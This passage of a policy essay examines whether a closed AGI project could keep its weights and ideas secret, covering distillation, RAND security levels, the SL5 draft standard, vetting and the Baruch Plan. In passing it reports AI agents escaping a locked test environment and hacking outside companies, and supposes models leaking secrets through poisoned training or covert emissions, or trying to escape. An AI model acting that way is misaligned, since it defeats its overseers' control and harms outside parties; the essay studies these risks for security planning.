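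The rival still has to run the training. Ho supposes this takes three months, during which the leaders move further ahead. He also notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend far more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. If copying were enough, they would not need so many experiments.

Reasoning models spread fast because computing power wasn't what held developers back. Epoch's estimates imply that turning DeepSeek's V3 into R1 took only about a fifth as much computing as training V3 had. Epoch also estimates, very tentatively, that R1 took a tenth of the computing that went into o1. DeepSeek already had most of what it needed and lacked only the method. A closed project would most need to protect algorithmic secrets like this one, since rivals could use them at once.

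Followers also need less computing power than the leader did. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5, and it scored 148 on Epoch's index against GPT-5's 150. Epoch roughly estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh as much computing power. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power therefore seems able to match an older model within months of its release. Overtaking the leader is harder, and Ho doubts that companies with so little computing power can do it. Ho also thinks American spending on data centers and limits on chip exports to China could widen the gap over the next few years.

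### Keeping the model unreleased

If a company never lets outsiders use a model, they will find it almost impossible to distill. The company also avoids showing them what is possible. Knowing what was possible helped the companies that followed o1.

How much time this would gain depends on how much the followers rely on distillation. Suppose that it makes a rival's computing power go *k* times as far, and that better chips and methods multiply the value of the rival's computing power by *g* each year. Losing distillation would then set the rival back by

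log *k* ÷ log *g* years.

If *k* is 3 and *g* is 10, the setback is about six months, which would lengthen a four-month gap to about ten. If *k* is 5 instead, the gap would be just over a year. Both values of *k* fit Ho's "several-fold" saving, but the value of *g* is an assumption. The calculation does not apply to competitors that do not distill anyone else's models.

A company that withholds its best model gives up the revenue from selling it. AI companies need that money for chips, so withholding the model might slow the company's own progress unless investors or a government made up the difference. The company could still sell older models, or offer the new one only to customers it trusts, although a customer's employee can leak what the company shares, as happened to Mistral. A company can also use an unreleased model in its own research. In April 2026 Ho thought the benefit was still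 modest but expected it to grow within a few years. If it does, a company would lose less by withholding a model and could lengthen its lead.

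## Whether security measures could keep a closed AGI project closed

A company that withholds its best model gains time only if nobody steals the model. The critics' third premise is that an AGI project would be no easier to guard than past secret programs. This fits recent practice fairly well, since Google took nineteen months to notice that Ding was copying its files. A project that put security first might do much better. Since 2024, specialists have worked out in some detail what such security would involve, and their plans suggest which secrets a project could realistically protect.

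### RAND's five security levels

Most of this work builds on *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, an American nonprofit research organization. The report draws on interviews with about 30 specialists from government, AI companies and the security industry. It defines five security levels by the strongest attack that a system at each level would probably stop.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough size of the attack | Examples of what the level adds |
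|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights stay on servers and off laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million, or one insider | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
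| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | The weights sit on a completely isolated network |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND describes even SL5 only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations.

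SL4 is the closest match to Yudkowsky's "adequate" grade, under which even a major government would need a nonroutine effort to steal secrets unnoticed. SL4 should stop operations of a size that RAND estimates the top states can run more than 100 times a year, which makes such operations routine. But Yudkowsky also asked for a server room cut off from outside networks, and RAND requires complete isolation only at SL5.

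RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

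### Where the leading companies stand

Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024) that no company met SL3. By 2026, a newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, put the leading companies at roughly SL3, which should stop criminals and insiders but not states.

Both are outsiders' judgments, and there are reasons to think the newer one is generous. The same article mentions a reported breach in April 2026 by an unauthorized group that reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but SL3 is supposed to cover contractors too. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said AI researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. A company that allowed this would fail SL2.

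Anthropic says it is "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", as quoted in the blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. "Most attackers" may not include the few intelligence agencies that matter most to a closed AGI project.

If the companies are at about SL3, they are one level below what Yudkowsky called adequate and two below SL5. A leading state that wanted their models could probably steal them.

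### The draft standard for SL5

The most detailed plan for closing that gap comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025. It published the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026. About 100 engineers and security specialists from AI companies, government and data centers take part in the group's technical work. The draft's acknowledgments include security executives at Anthropic and OpenAI, which does not imply their endorsement. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to, so the draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

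Its assumed attacker is the one in the last row of RAND's table, with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of anything publicly known, working for years with up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. The company it describes is close to automating AI research and gets more value from using its best model internally than from selling it. This makes the problem easier, because a closed AGI project could take its models offline. RAND had assumed that companies would need to keep their models online for customers, and said that running such a service at SL5 would take more research.

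Thiergart and colleagues would put all development, training and internal use of the protected models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The network could link several sites over encrypted lines. Each line would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic.

Inside this network, the company would keep the weights in still more isolated areas called weight enclaves, each within a single building. Only code that the company had tested and cryptographically signed could run there, and nobody could open an interactive programming session. Hardware at the edge of each enclave would limit how fast data could leave. Experiments that AI models design and run would take place on confined machines elsewhere in the network.

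The rooms would follow American government rules for handling top intelligence material. They would normally have no windows, wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Metal shielding would block radio emissions, which spies can use to reconstruct what a computer is doing. According to the draft, an advanced AI might also deliberately vary those emissions to send messages out.

Every job would get one of five sensitivity levels. All staff would fill in a long disclosure form modeled on the one for government clearances, and the company would screen them again every 13 to 18 months. People at the third level would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at the fourth would also report their travel. Only people at the fifth could enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two authorized people would have to be present at all times. Two people,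 at least one of them from the fifth level, would have to approve operations on the weights.

Parts of this plan depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. The chips in an enclave should protect the weights even from the computer that hosts them, but the draft notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host's processor for some of this protection. Chip makers have to build such features in before they finalize a design. Nobody has a reliable way to screen incoming data for material planted to corrupt a model, and the draft leaves open whether any long-distance link could withstand a leading state. If none could, a company might have to train each model at a single site. The draft also lets each company's own security chief certify its buildings, but it raises the question of whether such a certificate means much.

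### Why weights are easier to guard than ideas

The cap on outgoing data is the draft's most distinctive defense. The time a thief needs is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection:

time = size ÷ speed.

The draft does not specify the speed. According to RAND, the weights of leading models take up terabytes, so suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes, or two trillion bytes.

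| What leaves | Size | At 1 megabyte a second | At 10 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full weights | 2 terabytes | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| The weights, rounded to a quarter of the size | 500 gigabytes | 6 days | 1.6 years |
| Four billion tokens of the model's answers | 16 gigabytes | 4.4 hours | 19 days |
| A note describing a key idea | 10 kilobytes | A hundredth of a second | 1 second |

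At the lower speed, the full weights would be years out of date by the time the transfer finished. The limit is built into the hardware, so it would hold even if an intruder controlled every program in the enclave and nobody noticed. The older programs had no comparable protection for their documents. A model is easier to steal than a uranium plant, but a limit like this would make it much harder to steal than a blueprint.

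Even with the cap, the four billion tokens in the third row could leave the enclave in under three weeks at roughly four bytes a token, and DeepSeek used about that many to distill R1 into smaller models. Thiergart and colleagues list a model's outputs among the things to protect for this reason. A thief would still have to get the outputs from the enclave out of the isolated network. The cap also doesn't prevent physical theft, since two terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive, so the draft also restricts who enters the rooms and requires two people to be present.

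A slow connection also limits the project's own work. Suppose that 10,000 AI agents inside the enclave each write 20 words a second, at six bytes a word. Sending out all of that text would require 1.2 megabytes a second, enough to copy out the weights in 19 days. If the project sent out only 1% of the text, it would need 12 kilobytes a second, and copying out the weights would take over five years. The draft suggests similar ways to reduce output, such as removing the models' written reasoning and sending out only high-level plans for weaker models to carry out. RAND's experts argued heatedly about caps on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, and others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

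No cap could stop the ten-kilobyte note. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report published in July, extends the five levels to algorithmic secrets. It points out that an idea's value has little to do with its size. Participants in the report's workshop attested that the key mechanism of the transformer is simple enough to leak in a chance conversation at a party. Ideas also exist in many places at once, including code, chat messages, slides and the heads of everyone who works with them.

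The paper lists 44 ways to steal an idea, from hacking to looking over someone's shoulder on a train. The 20 experts consulted for it worried most about people, including employees who unintentionally reveal too much at conferences or in conversation. They judged several methods feasible even for amateurs, such as using exposed passwords or learning secrets from former employees.

The main measure Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalization. At their second security level, the company shares sensitive work only with the teams that need it. At the third, it formally defines the compartments and bans personal devices. At the fourth, it separates the compartments cryptographically and restricts foreign travel. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, all work happens at approved sites, and some staff may have to live there.

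This would be stricter than Los Alamos, where Groves let scientists discuss the whole problem because the design was so hard. AI researchers also often need to combine ideas from several areas, so an AGI project would face the same pressure to let them talk freely. The critics' third premise therefore looks right for ideas. An AGI project would be no easier to guard than the bomb project, and its staff could resign.

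The fourth premise depends heavily on which kind of secret gets out. A rival that steals the weights and has the chips to run them wipes out the project's whole lead at once. A rival that steals ideas still has to train its own model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by about two-thirds a year between 2012 and 2023. Stealing a year's worth of such improvements would therefore make a rival's chips about three times as effective. If the rival's effective computing power otherwise grows tenfold a year, the theft saves it about six months. A project with a two-year lead could lose that much and still finish a year of safety work before the rival caught up, but not if its weights were stolen.

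### Whether private vetting is enough

Thiergart and colleagues list the limits of private vetting first among their open questions. A company may use only the records that the law lets private employers see. It cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's name, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely it monitors staff. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open how to screen non-US citizens. They suggest that companies may need classified government contracts, arrangements for sharing information, or a new law.

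Some of their rules require employees to report second jobs and foreign contacts. These address the known AI cases, since Ding hid a second job and Alfozan allegedly had a foreign contact. But such rules work only if employees obey them or the company checks.

Government vetting would give companies more information, but its record is mixed. The British government cleared Fuchs, and Snowden had access to top-secret files as a cleared contractor. A volunteer like Hall, who was a teenager when he offered to spy, has little past to investigate. SL5 probably requires government vetting because governments know so much about foreign intelligence services, but vetting is unlikely to catch everyone.

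The two-person rule is a useful backup. If one custodian in 1,000 were willing to steal the weights, and willingness were independent, the chance that both members of a random pair were willing would be one in a million. Spies sometimes recruit one another, so the true risk would be higher. The rule also protects only things that a thief must take or copy, such as the weights. It can't stop an employee from remembering an idea and repeating it at home.

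### The case against trying to stop superpowers

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI companies should not try to keep out the most capable states. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads Meta's AI work. They call "superpower-proof" security implausible and would instead protect models from well-resourced terrorist groups and from insiders who want to release them on principle. This is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale.

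Their main reason is the effect stronger security would have on the workforce. They say that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that many other researchers would struggle to get a clearance. Forcing these people out would send their talent abroad. The company would then have to move everyone else to an isolated site, and the whole effort could take years. They also consider a public release worse than theft by a rival superpower, because nobody can undo a release and terrorists are far more likely than states to use a model to make biological weapons.

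The objection about staff applies to the current SL5 draft. Every terminal on the isolated network would be in a protected room, so each researcher would need either the top clearance or a constant escort who had it. A company with hundreds of researchers could hardly escort most of them all day. The draft does not exclude anyone by nationality, but thorough background checks are harder for people who have lived mostly in other countries, as the US Army found with Fuchs.

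Hendrycks and colleagues also have a strategic reason to prefer weaker secrecy. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that bids for AI dominance, and think this shared threat can keep the peace much as nuclear deterrence did. For that to work, states must be able to see what their rivals are building. A project that nobody could see into might frighten a rival into attacking it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies.

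This is a serious argument that strong security, and therefore closure, would be unwise, but it doesn't support the claim that such security is impossible. The paper offers little support for that claim beyond the people and time that security would require. It does not discuss limiting how fast weights can be transferred out. The pessimism is well founded for ideas, which hundreds of researchers may need to know, but much less so for weights.

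Other specialists also doubt that companies can manage security alone. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts in the field what mattered most. The top priority was a national strategy for deterring foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI, which ranked above every technical measure. Tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights ranked eighth. Several authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services, but a deterrence strategy would have to come from the government.

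### How AI changes attack and defense

RAND measured attackers by the people and money they could commit, and AI is letting attackers do more with both. Gekker and colleagues note that AI helps attackers find weaknesses and launch cyberattacks on a larger scale. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* likewise warns that AI will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources.

Suppose AI tools let one professional do the work of ten. A lone hacker could then do as much skilled work as the criminal groups that SL3 is meant to stop. A gang of ten could do the work of the 100 specialists in a standard operation by a leading state, though it would still lack the state's legal cover and ability to intercept communications.

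RAND defines its security levels by which attacks a company can stop, so a company can drop a level without changing anything if attackers improve. Measures that would have stopped a million-dollar criminal operation in 2024 may not stop one in 2027. AI makes it cheaper to find software flaws, which most weakens defenses that depend on software having none. But AI can't send two terabytes through a ten-kilobyte connection any faster, which strengthens the case for putting the most important limits in hardware.

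Defenders can use the same models to search their own systems for flaws before an attacker does, and a company with an unreleased model may have a better tool than anyone outside. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked using AI to write more secure code fifth in importance. AI can also read records that no human has time to read. A system that examined every upload might have caught Ding in the first week. But attackers need only one flaw that the defenders missed, and defenders may need months to replace old equipment.

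The most helpful change for a closed project may be needing fewer people. If AI systems do most of the research, a few dozen people might supervise work that once took a thousand, and insider risk falls with every person removed. That would also answer much of the objection about the workforce, since a company could vet 50 people far more thoroughly than 1,000. RAND's experts disagreed about whether companies could limit access to the weights to the low tens of people, but automated research would make that more practical.

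But the AI systems then become insiders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access may reveal one team's secrets to another, and that an attacker could corrupt a model's training data so that it later leaks information it has learned. If a model has learned the project's own methods, someone who stole its weights could ask it about them. The model might also try to escape. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned AI as an insider threat and think many of the same defenses would help, but they leave measures designed for it to later versions.

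### What security costs

Strong security slows research. Under the SL5 draft, engineers would have to test and sign every program before it could access the weights, and they could not experiment with the weights directly. People would have to review suspicious data before it entered the network. Compartmentalization would keep researchers from learning what colleagues had already tried, as Szilard complained it did in the Manhattan Project.

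Strict security also makes hiring harder. A researcher who can choose between employers may not want one that restricts travel, asks about relationships and forbids working from home. During the war, scientists accepted harsher restrictions because they believed that the work was urgent and the secrecy temporary. An AI company would be asking people to accept such restrictions while competitors offered similar work without them.

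The burden of security grows steeply with the level of protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the first two levels of protection for ideas to cause little trouble, the third to impose noticeable limits, and the top two to change how a company operates. Experts generally agreed that strong security was needed and would be expensive, but disagreed about whether it was worth the expense for a given company.

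Security measures that slow a project use up some of the lead they are meant to protect. Suppose that a project is eighteen months ahead and needs twelve for its safety work, which leaves six for leaks and security delays together. If strong security slows the project by four months and leaks shorten its lead by only one more, it has a month to spare. Weak security might slow it by only one month, but if a theft then saves the rival eight, the project falls three months short. A company whose nearest competitor is only weeks behind cannot fit in twelve months of safety work at any level of security.

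For this reason, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* recommends SL3 for current models, even though its author thinks only SL5 could give real assurance of safety. A careful company that adopted SL5 alone would lose ground to less careful ones and come under pressure to rush. Requiring SL5 of all the leading American companies would remove that disadvantage among them, but not against developers abroad. IFP proposes a national effort to reach SL5, and Gekker and colleagues want public money for protections that no company could justify commercially.

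## Whether leaky secrecy favors distributed development

The critics' fifth premise contains two conclusions. One is that nobody should require closure, because no project can achieve it. The other is that many groups should develop AGI, because a single project would leak anyway. A person can accept either conclusion and reject the other. For example, a government might give up on secrecy and still want a single project that it can supervise.

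### When nobody can meet the standard

Saying that a project "requires" closure can mean that it needs closure or that it is being ordered to achieve it. Evidence that closure is unachievable undermines the order but does not show that the project can do without closure. In the same way, a patient with failed kidneys requires a transplant even if no kidney is available, though it would be pointless to order a hospital to supply one.

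Yudkowsky took it as fact that an AGI project without closure ends in catastrophe. He also rejected the obvious ways of getting more security. He doubted that anyone could trust the leaders of an organization able to provide military-grade protection. A single worldwide project with far more computing power than anyone else could spend ten extra years on safety, but Yudkowsky graded this option "Unrealistic" and advised against even trying. He expected an attempt to create another dangerous competitor, and thought the people likely to control a successful project might cause suffering on a vast scale. He still did not relax his standards for a project, and told the researcher who had asked for his advice that there were no good ones to join.

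Yudkowsky did not think closure would be enough, either. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he said that a handful of cooperating projects could not stop someone else from building AGI and killing everyone "3 months or 2 years later". He thought a few major governments could not stop it either, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

Yudkowsky's standard can guide some decisions even if no project can meet it. A researcher who accepts it would not join any existing project, and a philanthropist would not fund a new one. A law that allowed only projects able to keep their code from spies would in effect forbid AGI until somebody learned how to do that. Critics can fairly object, however, that a single pass-or-fail standard gives a company little reason to spend money on better secrecy if it expects to fail however hard it tries.

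The objection is stronger when a company is deciding whether to improve its security a little. Yudkowsky described the chance of success as an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the bottom, so a project that is weak in most respects gains almost nothing by fixing one weakness. He thought DeepMind might begin to raise its chance of success by closing off its research, but only if it also had adequate operational security, trustworthy command and a real understanding of the safety problem.

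Other people think partial closure is worth having because it lengthens the project's lead by months. Whether they are right depends on how long the safety work will take. Suppose that any length from zero to 24 months is equally likely. A three-month lead then has a 12.5% chance of being long enough, and a nine-month lead has a 37.5% chance, so imperfect secrecy that added those six months would triple the chance. But if the work takes at least a year, as Yudkowsky assumed, the extra six months would not be enough.

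A commenter quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* used to think slowing down was pointless, but changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents had sped up the best safety researchers he knew. He now thinks six more months "might decide how this goes". This is a reasonable case for the middle position, although the same agents also help rivals catch up.

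### A leak to one rival and a release to everyone

The history of espionage doesn't show that wide access is safer than a single leaky project, because a theft usually gives the technology to only one more party, while a public release gives it to everyone.

Yudkowsky saw little difference between the code reaching several states and reaching the whole public, because he expected disaster either way. For anyone less pessimistic, the number of holders matters a great deal. If each holder of a dangerous model has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 2% with two holders and about 63% with 100. These figures are for independent, equally dangerous holders and leave out any who would use the model to prevent harm.

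The NSA's stolen hacking tools illustrate the difference between theft and public release. No known wave of attacks took place while only the thieves had the tools, but attackers used one of them, EternalBlue, around the world within a month of its release.

The stolen bomb designs also spread slowly. After the Soviet Union, Britain got the bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, according to Ord, though the difficulty of making plutonium and enriched uranium would have slowed other countries even with the blueprints. Ord adds that countries overlooked some openly published wartime results that they needed. The Soviets took three years to recognize the value of an American paper on neptunium, which decays into plutonium, and did so only after their spies' reports drew attention to the subject. AI companies probably can't count on their publications being overlooked like this, since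 so many rivals now read them.

The critics have a better argument about who receives a leak. Most of Congress didn't know about the bomb project, but Stalin learned of it through his spies. A leaky AGI project would similarly deny the technology to people who obey the law while the most capable thieves obtained it. If those thieves were the most dangerous possible holders, releasing the technology to everyone else would add only safer ones, who could at least prepare to defend themselves. But a foreign intelligence service is probably not the most dangerous holder. Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about terrorists, who are unlikely to steal the technology from a well-guarded laboratory but could easily download it if it were released.

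### Several competing companies

Competing companies now do most AI development. The best argument for this arrangement is that it limits the concentration of power. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* quotes a newspaper article in which Zuckerberg calls it dangerous to believe that "the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power". He expects competing systems to keep one another in check. Barnett and Scher (2025) consider the arrangement extremely unsafe, but even they grant in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that it brings economic benefits quickly, provokes other countries less than a national project would and is easy to put in place.

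A company that slows down alone will lose ground to its competitors. AI companies' own employees made this argument on July 28, 2026, in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Its signers include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). The letter warns that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that progress, but does not call for a slowdown now. According to thezvi, 1,224 employees had signed by the next day, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the request. By one tally, the signers made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff and 3% of OpenAI's.

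These people know the competitive pressure firsthand, so their testimony is good evidence that it exists. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training. Altman later said developers might have to pace AI progress to give society time to adapt. A company can evidently stop for a while after a scare, but a year of safety work would be much harder to justify while competitors kept going. The incident also matters for closure, because a model that can break out of a locked environment could take secrets with it.

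Leaks also weaken the case for competing companies because each company is another place to steal from. If five companies each have a 10% chance per year of losing their best model's weights, the chance that at least one loses them in a given year is about 41%. When the companies are only weeks apart, a foreign state that is many months behind would gain nearly as much by stealing from any of them as from the leader. An American competitor would gain only weeks, so spreading development out does reduce what companies can gain by stealing from one another.

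### Open-weight release

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24, is the year's main statement of the case for open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among its signers by early August, including Nvidia, Amazon, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI joined later, but Anthropic is not on the list.

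Most of the letter concerns competition, cost and customers' control over their own technology, but the signers also make a safety argument based partly on leaks. They write that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They think relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that more people can find and fix the flaws in an open model.

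An open-weight developer has less to protect, since anyone may download its weights. But the letter's signers do not say that companies should publish everything. They want customers to use cheaper open models for most work and to reserve "frontier-scale capability" for the hardest problems. Several of them sell closed models. The letter therefore gives little support for releasing the code and weights of an AGI.

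The main objection is that a release is permanent. The signers concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The Center for AI Safety points out that malicious users can remove an open model's safeguards, whereas the developer of a closed model can block new methods of misuse as they appear. It also doubts that defenders would keep up, because an advanced model might help design a vaccine against an engineered disease, but many people would die before the vaccine was ready.

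Even leaky secrecy is better than open release if delay is useful. A closed model with a 10% chance per year of being stolen and published has a 59% chance of staying private for five years. Defenders can use the months before open-weight models catch up to fix the software flaws that closed models find.

### A shared international project

Several countries could also build AGI together and share control of it. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. He argues that it could be more legitimate, safer and less prone to misuse than projects run by one company or one country. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, and then absorb the remaining projects. Access to advanced chips would give countries and companies a reason to join. The partnership would train its largest models at facilities with extensive security, so its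 members would share control while the technology stayed in a few places.

A shared project would address the race directly, because former competitors would be working together. But it would still have to keep its work secret, and the record of past partnerships is discouraging. Fuchs and Khan both gained access through partner organizations. The project's security would be limited by its least careful member. If the critics are right that secrets leak, their evidence counts against this form of distributed development more than any other.

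Countries left out of the partnership might also see it as a threat. One of the 43 works reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) concludes that rivals cannot be expected to find a plan fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of his plan, by which time they might have built a competing project. Including China from the start would avoid this, but the members would then share their work with the country whose spies they most fear.

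### Niels Bohr and the Baruch Plan

The idea of sharing control of a dangerous technology because secrecy cannot last is older than the first nuclear test. According to Ord, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought that science had to be completely open and rise above national disputes. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and President Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin negotiating over international control. In a memorandum that July, he warned of an arms race and called for a complete exchange of information and some guarantee of common security. He did not explain how inspections would work or what would happen to existing weapons.

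Neither leader did as he asked. Yet telling Stalin that the project existed would have given away very little, because Soviet intelligence had known of the American work since early 1942. Secrecy also gave Stalin a reason for distrust. Ord notes that a spy, probably the British diplomat Donald Maclean, reported in February 1945 that the United States and Britain were trying to corner the world's uranium. Stalin therefore knew that his allies were secretly working against him. This is the best historical support for Bohr's position, because it shows that keeping a secret a rival already knows offers little protection and can make the rival harder to deal with.

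Bohr's approach might still have failed. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Stalin saw scientific exchange mainly as a way to extract information from the Americans. In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who managed American wartime science, made a more cautious proposal. They expected other countries to catch up within four years, and suggested sharing the science while keeping manufacturing and military details secret.

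The United States came closest to giving up its nuclear monopoly in 1946. That March, advisers led by Oppenheimer produced a plan for the State Department, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They thought inspections alone would not work, so they wanted a United Nations authority to own all the world's uranium and carry out all the dangerous work. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would have an advantage if the arrangement collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement was to rely on transparency and cooperation instead of immediate punishment.

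The financier Bernard Baruch made the American proposal much harsher before presenting it to the United Nations in June. He wanted violators punished swiftly, possibly by atomic attack, with no Soviet veto over the punishment. His plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources, from which the Americans would have learned a great deal before they had to give up anything. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries destroy all atomic weapons within three months and that the veto remain. In the final vote in December, ten countries voted in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

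Secrecy within the American government damaged these efforts. Groves expected the American monopoly to last because he was secretly buying up uranium, but he would not share this evidence. Bush, Conant and Szilard thought the Soviets could get enough ore, but secrecy rules kept them from making their case. Groves persuaded President Truman that the monopoly would last a long time, which made an agreement seem less urgent. Secrecy also confused the military. A January 1946 war plan called for 196 atomic bombs, but the country had only about seven even at the end of that year.

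When news of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946, it reduced support for international control among both officials and the public. Even some scientists backed away from it, amid rumors that Congress would investigate the staff at Oak Ridge. Polls from September 1945 had already found that about 90% of Americans surveyed agreed with the critics that the United States could not keep the secret of the bomb for long, but about 70% still did not want to share it.

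Zaidi and Dafoe do not think better policymaking would have saved the plan. Stalin was determined to have his own bomb, and many American officials wanted to keep theirs to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed more than Moscow would accept. Gromyko wrote some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building a bomb.

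The failure of the Baruch Plan is therefore strong evidence that distrustful rivals find it hard to share control of a powerful technology. It is weaker evidence about Bohr's untried idea that Washington should approach Moscow while the two were still allies. Hatz also describes an argument that the superpowers could agree on the later Non-Proliferation Treaty only because each was by then vulnerable to the other. If so, leaks might eventually make an agreement on AI easier by closing the gap between the two sides, though the world would first have to survive the race.

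### An agreement to halt

If closed projects leak and open ones are dangerous, perhaps nobody should build AGI yet. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, argue for this mainly because they think nobody knows how to control an AI much more capable than people. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide, and then use it for a halt that might last decades. They compare the risks of this plan with those of three others: a US government project that races for dominance, light regulation of competing companies, and a standoff in which countries slow one another down by threatening sabotage.

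| Plan | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad values or rulers locked in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher, who favor the first plan, based these ratings on their own judgment and assumed that countries would carry the plan out. They admit that a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy.

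A halt would depend less on secrecy than a closed project does, because there would be no lead to protect. A country that stole a training method could not use it if inspectors watched every large collection of chips. Chips are also easier to control than ideas. Belfield notes that many steps in making advanced chips each rely on only one to three companies, while each type of equipment covered by nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

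But a halt would need some secrecy. Barnett and Scher include the security of model weights and algorithmic secrets in their research agenda for a pause. Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training it, so inspectors might miss a thief who used one. Better methods would also undermine limits on chips. If they kept cutting the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds a year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips at the start of a halt would need about 1,200 after four years and about 140 after six, and inspectors could hardly track every group of 140 chips.

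Governments could not rely on secrecy to prevent this. At the Los Alamos leak rate, 1,000 people who guarded a method for twenty years would leak it about six times on average. Governments would instead have to stop most research on better methods, so thousands of researchers in many countries would have to give up their work rather than just keep it secret. Inspectors would also need access to places that governments want to hide from foreign spies, which was one of the obstacles in 1946.

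Political support for being able to slow AI development grew in the summer of 2026. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" asks for tools that overlap a good deal with an off switch, although most of its signers have not called for a halt. Nate Soares of MIRI, whose criticism thezvi reprints, called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft about the danger. He also doubted that security measures could restrain an AI that was rapidly improving itself. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 200 participants in an assembly of Nobel laureates called for efforts to make a coordinated slowdown possible. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on September 4, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 letter went further and called for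 a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Center for AI Safety reports that over 50,000 people signed it.

OpenAI endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" and also signed the letter in favor of open weights. The two positions are compatible if companies release only models that would be safe to leave in circulation during a slowdown. A government that steals a dangerous model can still agree to stop using it and let inspectors check, but there is nobody in particular to negotiate with once a company has published the weights.
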